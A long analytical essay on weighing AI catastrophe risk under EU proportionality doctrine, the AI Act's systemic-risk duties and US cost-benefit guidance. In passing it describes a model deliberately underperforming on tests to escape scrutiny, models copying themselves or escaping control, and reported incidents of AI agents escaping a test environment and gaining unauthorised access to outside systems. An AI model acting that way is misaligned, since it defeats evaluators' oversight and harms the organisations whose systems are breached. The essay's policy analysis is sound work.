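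Expert opinion would count if it came with reasons. A report by independent scientists that explained how a catastrophe could happen and cited tests of each step would qualify even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The one-sentence warning about extinction that many leading AI scientists signed in 2023 would not be enough, for the same reason that the animal nutrition committee's reply about the rats was not. Surveys of experts' probability estimates have a similar defect because they record beliefs without the evidence behind them. A developer's unpublished evaluations would not meet the transparency requirement, and *Blaise* suggests that officials should not rely mainly on a developer's own studies even if they are published.

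The argument that AI must be restricted because nobody can prove it safe could not meet the standard in *Pfizer*, because it demands zero risk. The argument that the possible loss is so large that evidence hardly matters would also fail, and the German judges rejected it too in the collider case. On the reasoning in *Pfizer*, a thorough public assessment could probably show that some routes to an AI catastrophe are more than purely hypothetical. Extinction would be the hardest outcome to support, because the final steps towards it have the least evidence.

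### Alexy's weight formula

A risk that clears this bar still has to outweigh the restriction. The judges in *Pfizer* did this weighing in words. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expresses it as arithmetic in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003):

Concrete weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right that the state restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest that it protects. I, for intensity, is how badly the restriction damages the right, or how badly the protected interest would suffer without the restriction, scored as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). W is the general importance of the right or interest, apart from the facts of the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, scored as 1 (reliable), 1/2 (plausible) or 1/4 (merely not evidently false). If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the interest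 and the restriction is disproportionate, and if it is below 1, the restriction stands. If it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose.

Alexy applies the formula to a ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The court accepted that the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers were only plausible. Even a serious danger then scores 4 × 1/2 = 2, so with equal general importance on both sides, the ban could survive only if its interference with liberty was at most moderate.

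The same method applies to *Pfizer*. If the ban seriously interfered with Pfizer's business and the evidence of danger was plausible, the result is 4/2 = 2 and the ban fails. But the judges gave public health more weight than economic considerations. If health counts double, the result is 4/4 = 1, and the Council may choose whether to impose the ban.

Now suppose an AI catastrophe scores 4 for intensity, and both sides have equal general importance. The effect of the restriction on developers is certain. The results are:

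| Restriction on developers | Reliable evidence of danger (1) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Not evidently false (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4: stands | 1/2: stands | 1: legislature chooses |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2: stands | 1: legislature chooses | 2: fails |
| Serious (4) | 1: legislature chooses | 2: fails | 4: fails |

On the weakest evidence, the catastrophe scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 and is outweighed by a moderate restriction, which scores 2. Any serious harm scores 4 before the discount for weak evidence, whether it kills a thousand people or all eight billion people on Earth.

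An expected-value calculation gives very different results for these two cases. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 and the restriction would eliminate that risk. If a thousand lives are at stake, the restriction saves a tenth of a life on average, worth $1 million at the American value of $10 million per life. If eight billion are at stake, it saves 800,000 lives on average, worth $8 trillion.

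The formula also has no separate term for probability, because R measures the quality of the evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction that scientists had measured precisely could score the full 4, while a one-in-ten chance that rested on weak evidence would score 1. A judge could correct this by grading an improbable harm as less intense, but Alexy gives no rule for doing so.

### Finer scales and the case for a cap

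The assumption of equal importance is easy to question, since Alexy says that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action. If life scores 4 for W and the developers' freedom scores 1, the catastrophe on the weakest evidence scores 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 and outweighs the moderate restriction. The restriction is then justified, but it would also be justified if only a thousand lives were at stake.

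A finer scale can distinguish extinction from a thousand deaths. Alexy divides each of his three grades into three, which gives nine steps that double from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub, for example, is an interference of 256 weighed against a reason of 1. A middling restriction on AI developers scores 16. Extinction scores 256, which falls to 64 on the weakest evidence but still outweighs the restriction, so the restriction stands. If a thousand deaths belong at the bottom of the serious range, they score 64, which falls to 16 on the same evidence. This equals the restriction's score, so the legislature may choose whether to impose it.

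The nine steps still greatly compress the difference. Eight billion is eight million times a thousand, and a scale that doubled at each step would need about 23 steps to cover that gap. Alexy thinks that dividing the grades into three again would already produce grades such as "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody could understand or justify. He also allows finer grades of reliability, and if the weakest evidence scored 1/256, extinction would fall back to 1 and be outweighed again.

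The outcome therefore depends heavily on who designs the scales, and Riehm, a critic of the formula, objects that the way the scales are constructed is not transparent. Scholars also dispute whether the three grades only rank harms or also measure the distances between them, a question discussed in *On Apples and Oranges*. If the grades only rank harms, multiplying them has no clear meaning. Alexy accepts that the numbers illustrate legal judgements and do not replace them.

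A defender of the formula can argue that without a cap on intensity, describing a larger disaster could justify almost any restriction, much as the German judges warned in the collider case. Alexy's rule that more serious interferences with rights need more certain premises protects people from that. This is a good reason to demand evidence, but the bar against purely hypothetical risks already excludes invented disasters. Once a danger is shown to be more than hypothetical, ignoring the difference between a thousand deaths and eight billion is much harder to defend. A court could still require evidence while treating extinction as a graver harm than any other.

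### Adapting the formula to AI

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapted Alexy's method to drafts of the EU AI Act, which sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. They thought the drafts assigned these categories too rigidly by field of use. Their method has an assessor first build a realistic scenario from four elements borrowed from climate research: the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability and the existing safeguards. The assessor then derives a severity and a likelihood from the scenario and uses a grid to convert them into one of the four risk categories.

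The assessor then checks whether the category is proportionate. The category's burden scores 16 for unacceptable risk, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal. The assessor multiplies this score by the general importance of the value the AI system serves, then divides by the equivalent product for the value it threatens. A result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. In one example, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend serves public safety but threatens the principle that courts punish people only for their own guilt. Treating the tool as an unacceptable risk gives (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is at the upper limit of the acceptable range.

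Novelli and colleagues leave out Alexy's reliability score for simplicity, so weak evidence does not directly reduce the weight of a danger. Low likelihood does reduce it, but the grid measures likelihood coarsely, in five bands of 20 percentage points. In the lowest band, even a harm of the greatest severity counts as limited risk, a category that includes ordinary chatbots and whose main duty is transparency. A 19 per cent chance of catastrophe would therefore be classified the same way as a one-in-a-billion chance.

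Novelli and colleagues designed the method mainly for particular uses of AI, and the final AI Act has separate rules for systemic risk. The method's two stages conflict, though, when applied to an unlikely catastrophe. The grid places it in the limited-risk category. If the threatened value scores the maximum of 16 and general importance is equal, that category scores 2/16 on the proportionality check, far below the acceptable range. The high-risk category also fails, at 4/16, and only a prohibition passes, at 16/16. An assessor could remove the conflict by giving an unlikely harm a lower score, but would have no guidance on how much lower.

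## The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts most AI systems by their intended use. A model like the one behind ChatGPT can't be sorted this way because it can draft a contract, explain a disease or search software for flaws, so the Act has separate rules for these general-purpose AI models. The companies that develop them, called providers, have extra duties when a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. These duties are the EU's main legal response to the possibility of an AI catastrophe. Providers must look for extreme dangers and reduce them, but no rule sets a maximum probability of disaster.

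### Which risks and which models

The Act defines systemic risk as a danger specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The danger must have a significant impact on the EU market, because a model reaches so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

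The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum probability and, unlike American state laws on AI catastrophes, no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. The Act defines risk in general as a combination of probability and severity, but its definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harms, which need not be likely. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths would probably qualify if experts could explain how a model might cause them.

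Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, threats to democratic processes, help with making biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent. The largest harm it mentions is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, community or field of activity. It does not mention human extinction, though some of the listed dangers could in theory lead to it. Nothing in the Act gives extinction more weight than the loss of a city, much as Alexy's three-grade scale gives it no more weight than any other serious harm.

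Officials cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is, so the Act uses the amount of computation in its training as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, as strong forms of precaution do, but a provider that fails to rebut it faces extra duties rather than a ban.

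Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. These duties apply as soon as a model enters the systemic-risk category, however unlikely a catastrophe may be.

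### Precaution and the missing impact assessment

The Act refers to proportionality repeatedly but never mentions the precautionary principle. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) connects the Act's "proportionate and effective" approach to Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union. Article 56 of the Act requires measures for managing systemic risk to be proportionate and to take account of the risk's severity and probability.

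That omission probably makes little legal difference, because EU courts treat precaution as a general principle and apply it to laws that do not name it. The principle does appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under one of its recitals, precaution is important for systemic risks that scientists lack good enough data to assess fully, so providers should consider where AI research is heading when they look for risks. A provider that follows the Code therefore can't dismiss a danger merely because today's models are too weak to cause it.

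No EU institution published an assessment of what the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would cost or how much harm they might prevent. The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in April 2021, but that proposal contained no rules on these models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the release of ChatGPT almost two years later pushed negotiators to add systemic risk at a late stage.

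A court would be unlikely to strike down the rules for lacking an impact assessment, since the European Court of Justice upheld the electronic cigarette rules without one. A Commission decision to take a particular model off the market would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the Commission had not examined the consequences of acting and of not acting. That argument defeated most of the restrictions on the pesticide fipronil.

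### How a provider decides whether to proceed

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), written by independent experts whom the Commission appointed, turns the brief duties in Article 55 into a procedure. Providers may comply in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must then show the Commission that it is adequate.

Signatories start by identifying risks. They must all examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios describing how the model could lead to harm.

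The provider next analyses the risk. It collects evidence from published research, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts, and tests the model. It then maps how the model could lead to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The provider may give these estimates as numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability of a catastrophe and "high" for its impact.

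Letting companies describe probabilities in words is sensible when nobody has data for a number, but it hides differences that could decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. One company might call a one-in-twenty chance "unlikely", while another might use the same word for one in a million. If the harm were ten million deaths, a one-in-twenty chance would justify almost any affordable safeguard. A one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss of ten deaths, and a cost-benefit analyst would reject a $10 billion testing programme.

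The provider then sets its acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define tiers of capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. A provider might place a model in a low tier if it only repeats textbook biology, in a higher one if it helps a novice make a known pathogen, and in the top one if it helps experts design a new one. The provider must explain why a model in a given tier, with given safeguards, would be acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests missed something, the model later improves or users learn to evade its safeguards.

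Providers must define the tiers by capabilities and may also include probability estimates. A company could therefore estimate the chance of a catastrophe, as the Code requires, but base its release decision only on a capability threshold. This makes the decision easier to check, because tests can show whether a model helps novices make a pathogen but not how many of them will try. The company's view of the likelihood of an attack still affects where it sets the threshold, but outsiders may not be able to see how.

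Finally, the provider compares the risks with its criteria. If it finds them acceptable, it may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. If not, it must first add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw it if it is already released, and then assess the risks again.

The provider itself therefore sets the acceptable level of risk, at least at first. This fits poorly with the *Pfizer* ruling, which treated that level as a political choice. An AI company has no democratic mandate, and it profits from releasing the model, while most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not its customers or shareholders. The best defence is that the company knows its model better than anyone else, and that the Commission can reject its reasoning afterwards. This defence depends on how well the Commission can check what companies tell it.

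The Code limits companies' discretion in choosing how to assess risk. Signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, so doubt favours more careful assessment. This is much milder than requiring proof of safety before release, because companies need to rule out risk conclusively only to justify using a less advanced method, not to proceed.

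Under one of the Code's commitments, providers must also assign people within the company to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor their management, and provide assurance that it works. These people need enough money, staff, information and computing power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, interprets the commitment partly through proportionality and partly through the EU principle that laws should be read in a way that gives them practical effect. Under the second principle, appointing a risk officer who has no access to the model would not meet the commitment.

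### How much testing is proportionate?

Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets how much testing a regulator may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) offers a method for deciding. The paper came out of workshops at the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Several of its authors work there, and others work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the RAND Corporation and organisations that test AI models. They wrote in a personal capacity, but the paper is the closest thing to an account of how the regulator's staff think about proportionality.

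Mougan and colleagues apply the three parts of the proportionality test to each evaluation. A suitable evaluation provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, concern the danger in question and meet scientific standards of measurement. An evaluation that every model passes or every model fails provides very little information, however much it costs.

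An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, staff time, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruption of its service. Suppose test A costs €100,000 and catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, test B costs €300,000 and also catches 60 per cent, and test C costs €1 million and catches 90 per cent. Test B is unnecessary because A catches as many for less money. Tests A and C are both necessary because no cheaper test catches as many as either does. Economists call a set of options like A and C a Pareto frontier.

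Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. In this invented example, C costs €900,000 more than A and catches an additional 30 per cent of dangerous models. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and catching it prevents the harm, C is worth the extra money when the harm would exceed €3 billion. If the harm would be ten million deaths, valued at €10 million each, C is worth it even if only one model in 33 million is dangerous. Mougan and colleagues give no such formula, and describe the choice as a normative judgement that science should inform. But the arithmetic suggests that even an expensive test will rarely be disproportionate if it works and the harm would be catastrophic.

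The regulator should base its choice on the latest estimate of the model's risk and on how reliable that estimate is. If no estimate exists, it can use early indicators such as the training data or the likely number of users. The regulator should also consider the provider's size, because a test that a large company can afford might seriously harm a small one. It should give less weight to burdens that the provider created itself.

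Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails at simplified versions of a dangerous task, it will probably fail at the real one, and testing can stop. If the result is unclear or worrying, the regulator may require longer and more realistic tests until the evaluators are confident enough. Mougan and colleagues think the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing the tests until then.

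They illustrate the method with an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Evaluation | Information | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code that contains planted flaws, so failure is reassuring but success is only a weak warning | Low |
| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack | Higher, because evaluators must set up several systems |
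| CyberGym | Covers many more flaws, with highly realistic tasks and stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

All three are on the frontier. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and move to the others if there were signs of higher risk.

Alexy's formula gives a danger less weight when the evidence for it is weak, whereas Mougan and colleagues treat low confidence as a reason to test more. Their response is better where testing is possible, because testing can replace a guess with evidence. It works less well for a long halt to development, which would cost far more and might produce no new information.

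Testing also cannot establish that a very small risk is small enough. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule lets evaluators conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of bad behaviour is below about three in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials with no bad behaviour, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Mougan and colleagues do not specify how much confidence is enough, and they list the minimum amount of information a test must provide as an open research question.

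Another weakness of starting with cheap, simple tests is the assumption that a model which fails them cannot do better. A model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed would escape the more demanding ones. A very capable model may also pass the simple tests, in which case its provider still has to pay for the expensive ones.

### Benefits, evidence and legal certainty

Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. He thinks regulators should weigh an AI system's benefits as well as its dangers, and consider what society loses by using AI too little. He also thinks rules should address particular applications rather than a technology as such, and that officials should classify risks using evidence. In his view, the Act includes no proper risk-benefit analysis, and its category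 of general-purpose models is inconsistent with a risk-based approach. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research.

The complaint about benefits is correct, and it also applies to the Code. At the acceptance step, a provider decides whether the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to consider how many lives the model might save through medical research. In practice, a provider is unlikely to forget the benefits, since it earns money from them. The greater danger is that it will underestimate harms to other people.

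Ebers's objection to regulating a technology is weaker for catastrophic risk. A hiring tool is dangerous only when an employer uses it, but a model that can copy itself to other computers is dangerous whatever product contains it. Ebers also demands empirical evidence, but acknowledges that risk-based regulation works best on problems that people can quantify and that a different approach may be more suitable for those they can't. An AI catastrophe is plainly a problem they can't quantify. Ebers thinks guidelines, codes and standards can fix the Act's faults without a new law.

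Carey criticises the same rules on different grounds. In finance, systemic risk means that the failure of one part can bring down the whole system, as in the mortgage crisis of 2008. Carey argues that for AI models, the term mostly reflects the fact that nobody knows what they will do. The Act turns this uncertainty into a legal category without resolving it, and leaves companies to decide what the category covers. It also sorts models into only two groups, with systemic risk or without. Carey thinks this abandons the idea that rules should become stricter as risk increases.

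Carey agrees that general-purpose AI needs regulation, and a legislature that waited until it could define the danger precisely would have to wait for the danger to occur. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine, which leaves companies less discretion than the Act does. It also requires providers to scrutinise greater risks more closely, so duties vary within the systemic-risk group. But Carey is right that companies make the most important decision, because they write the criteria for an acceptable risk.

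Carey also identifies a gap between models and systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product that people use. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the model, but a system built on it may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. An assistant with access to a company's email and bank account could do harm that its underlying model could not do alone.

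### Acceptable residual risk

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), the lawyer Fabian Teichmann proposes a standard for how much risk may remain after a provider has taken precautions. The standard comes from industrial safety, where engineers reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They rule out intolerable risks and largely ignore trivial ones. For risks in between, they add safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

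Teichmann matches these zones to the Act's categories. Prohibited uses, such as social scoring by governments, are intolerable. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or control power grids, are tolerable if the provider reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Because the Act contains no numerical limits, the acceptable level depends on the state of the art, the misuse a provider could reasonably foresee, and fundamental rights.

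Teichmann's framework mainly concerns high-risk systems, but using it would improve the Code's acceptance step, where providers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. A company can satisfy the Code by showing that its model stays below a threshold the company chose itself. Under Teichmann's standard, it would also have to adopt any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. For example, it would have to add a cheap filter that made it harder to get help with a pathogen, even if the model already met the company's criteria.

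What the standard requires still depends on the probability of catastrophe. A provider would have to adopt the imagined $10 billion testing programme if that probability were one in 1,000, but could reasonably call the cost grossly disproportionate if it were one in 100,000. When nobody knows which figure is right, the standard cannot be used to determine whether the provider must adopt the programme.

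Teichmann also treats the prohibitions as precaution, because they stop harm before it occurs. Yet most of the banned uses, such as manipulation and surveillance, have effects that people understand fairly well. The Act still allows models that might escape human control, where the uncertainty and the possible harm are greatest.

### Enforcement and amendments by late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in serious cases. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, which applies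 proportionality by starting with the mildest measure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two incidents from the summer soon tested the rules. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. In September a Commission spokesman had publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

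Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development. The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because a model might escape human control during testing, before its release.

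By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises these questions and an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want it to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

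Verification needs staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify compliance. It left the definition of systemic risk, the computing threshold and the Article 55 duties unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, and according to one of its recitals, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that fully follows the Code can therefore still face an investigation.

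The omnibus also partly addresses the gap Carey identified by strengthening the AI Office's authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It doesn't extend the systemic-risk duties to those systems. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, EU law imposes stricter duties for catastrophes that nobody can quantify than for many everyday uses of AI whose failures are much easier to count.

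## Circular A-4: how American agencies analyse a catastrophe they cannot quantify

An American agency that wanted to impose duties like those in the EU AI Act would normally have to estimate their costs and benefits first. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives guidance on how to do this in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003. OMB replaced the circular in November 2023 and returned to the 2003 text in February 2025. Under either version, an agency that does not know the probability of a disaster can still calculate how far a rule must lower that probability to be worth its cost.

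### The 2003 text and its short-lived replacement

The 2003 text has a short passage on outcomes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. An agency may describe several plausible scenarios and add any evidence about which is most likely. If the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider more research before it makes the rule. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects that this passage gives agencies no guidance on how to develop the scenarios or what to do with the results. The advice to do more research is also awkward for AI, because companies may release several generations of models before the research is finished.

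The 2023 revision kept the scenarios but pressed agencies harder to estimate effects. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) says an agency should not leave out an effect merely because the estimate is highly uncertain, since a rough figure is often more accurate than the zero that an omission implies. It still urges particular care with highly speculative effects, and notes that postponing a rule can be especially costly when the harm is irreversible.

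The revision also asked agencies to allow for risk aversion where it matters. People buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss, so removing a risk of ruin is worth more to them than the average loss it prevents. OMB offered a formula for this, with a default value of 1.4 for how quickly the value of extra income falls as a person's income rises. Under that formula, a small chance of losing half one's income counts as 1.6 times its expected loss, rising to 4.2 times for a loss of nine-tenths and about 13 times for a loss of 99 per cent.

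Agencies had little time to use the revised circular. It applied to proposed and interim final rules from 1 March 2024, but to other final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). President Trump ordered its withdrawal on 31 January 2025, and OMB lists the memorandum restoring the 2003 text under 12 February. The January date in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article in the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, probably refers to the president's order.

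The 2003 text appears to have stayed in force through 2026. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 shows no further change to the circular. In July, OIRA, the OMB office that reviews agencies' rules, released new guidance, but it was about public participation (Petersen, 2026, *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*). Some economists still want a new version. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), by one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports updating the circular, with some caveats.

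| | 2003 text, in force again | 2023 revision, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown probabilities | Scenarios, and perhaps more research before regulating | Scenarios, with no omission of an effect merely because it is uncertain |
| Break-even analysis | For benefits that agencies cannot quantify | The same, with the probability of a catastrophe as an example |
| Discount rates | 3% and 7% a year | 2% a year, falling slowly after 2079 |
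| Future generations | The same rates, plus an optional lower one | The falling rates |
| Whose losses count | Mainly those of US citizens and residents | A global view, where appropriate |

### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, an agency calculates how large an unknown benefit would have to be for a rule to cover its cost. Both versions of the circular recommend the method, and OMB gave catastrophes as an example in 2023. An agency may have a fair idea of how much damage an event would do but no good estimate of how far a rule would reduce its probability. It can then work out the necessary reduction:

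Necessary reduction in annual probability = annual cost of the rule / (deaths × value per life)

Suppose a rule on advanced AI costs $1 billion a year, and the feared event would kill all 340 million Americans. Valuing each life at $10 million, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. The rule's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the event's annual probability by at least $1 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 3 in 10 million. If the event would kill one million people, the loss is $10 trillion and the rule must lower the probability by at least 1 in 10,000.

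The first result looks less strange when one divides the cost among the population. The rule costs each American about $3 a year. A value of $10 million per statistical life means that people will pay $3 to avoid a 3-in-10-million chance of death, and the rule would reduce each person's risk by that amount.

These thresholds do not tell the agency whether its rule would reach them. That depends on how likely the event is without the rule and how much of the risk the rule removes. OMB used a pollution rule to show how to handle two unknowns together. The rule's measurable benefits fell $10 million short of its cost, but it might also prevent some of the 200,000 days of work or school that people missed each year because of pollution. It would break even if it prevented half of those days and each was worth $100, or all of them at $50. An agency could set out an AI rule costing $1 billion a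 year in the same way:

| Annual chance of the event without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove if 340 million would die | Share it must remove if one million would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 29% | Cannot break even |
| 1 in 10 million | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

Someone who puts the annual chance of extinction at one in 1,000 should accept almost any rule at this price that has some effect, while someone who puts it at one in 10 million should reject even one that would eliminate the risk. Break-even analysis therefore shows how much of the disagreement about probability matters to the decision, though it doesn't settle that disagreement. For example, people who put the chance at one in 100 and one in 10,000 should both support a rule at this price that removes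 1 per cent of the risk.

The method is easy to abuse. With a large enough imagined loss, the necessary reduction in risk becomes so small that nobody can show a rule fails to achieve it. If the agency counted all eight billion people on Earth, as the global view in the 2023 revision might have allowed, the threshold would fall to about one in 80 million. A useless rule would have the same threshold as an effective one with the same cost. OMB warned agencies not to imply that they know whether a rule's net benefits are positive when they cannot. An agency should also have to explain how its rule would interrupt the events that lead to disaster, which the arithmetic does not require.

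The calculation omits some of the rule's benefits and some of its costs. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the value of every living person's life does not capture the harm of extinction, which would also prevent all future lives. A rule may also slow useful innovation, a cost that OMB thought could be substantial but hard to measure. If the AI rule delayed medical advances that would have saved 100 lives a year, its annual cost would double to $2 billion, and every percentage in the table would double too.

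### Ten repeals for every new rule

Since January 2025, an agency that proposes a new regulation has had to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, even if its analysis is favourable. President Trump imposed this requirement in the same order that withdrew the 2023 revision. For the 2025 fiscal year, the order also required the total cost of new regulations, minus savings from repeals, to be well below zero. For later years, OMB sets each agency a limit. In March 2025, OMB issued guidance on applying the order, and in October it issued a memorandum on streamlining the review of deregulatory actions.

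This system counts a rule's costs but not its benefits. An agency whose AI rule costs $1 billion a year must offset that with savings elsewhere, even if the rule would prevent 5,000 deaths a year on average. That would be especially hard for a new AI regulator, which would have few old rules to repeal. The order exempts regulations that concern a national security function, so an agency would have a better chance of avoiding the limit if it described its rule as protection against AI-assisted biological weapons than if it described the same rule as consumer protection.

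### Discounting a distant catastrophe

Agencies give future benefits less weight than present ones, a practice called discounting. One reason is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its face value. The 2003 text requires agencies to present results at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The 7 per cent rate comes from a 1992 companion circular on federal spending programmes. OMB's director restored that circular in April 2025 (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

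The Biden administration thought these rates were too high. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) argued that they no longer matched economic data and had led agencies to undervalue rules with long-term benefits. The 2023 revision used 2 per cent, based on thirty years of returns on government debt. According to OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023), the rate would start to fall in 2080 and reach 1.1 per cent by 2164.

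The discount rate falls because nobody knows what future interest rates will be. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at the lower rate and about a tenth of a cent at the higher one, for an average of about 18.5 cents. A constant rate of 1.7 per cent, far below the 4 per cent midpoint, gives the same value. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates and averaged the resulting values in this way.

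The choice of rate has a modest effect over ten years and an enormous one over a century. The table gives the number of deaths today that would carry the same weight as one million deaths in the future, counting from 2026:

| Discount rate | One million deaths in 10 years | One million deaths in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 text) | 508,000 | 1,150 |
| 3% (2003 text) | 744,000 | 52,000 |
| 2%, then falling (2023 revision) | 820,000 | 154,000 |

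Suppose the government could spend $1 billion now to reduce the chance of an event that would kill a million people in 2126. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the spending would break even only if it cut that chance by nearly nine percentage points, but under the 2023 schedule of discount rates, a cut of about one in 1,500 would be enough.

Both versions of the circular say that future generations cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and that a society may not be entitled to discount their welfare as people discount their own. The 2003 text allows an agency to add a calculation at a lower but positive discount rate when a rule affects later generations. At 1 per cent, a million deaths a century from now count as 370,000 today. The results at 3 and 7 per cent stay in the analysis, so an opponent of the rule can still quote them.

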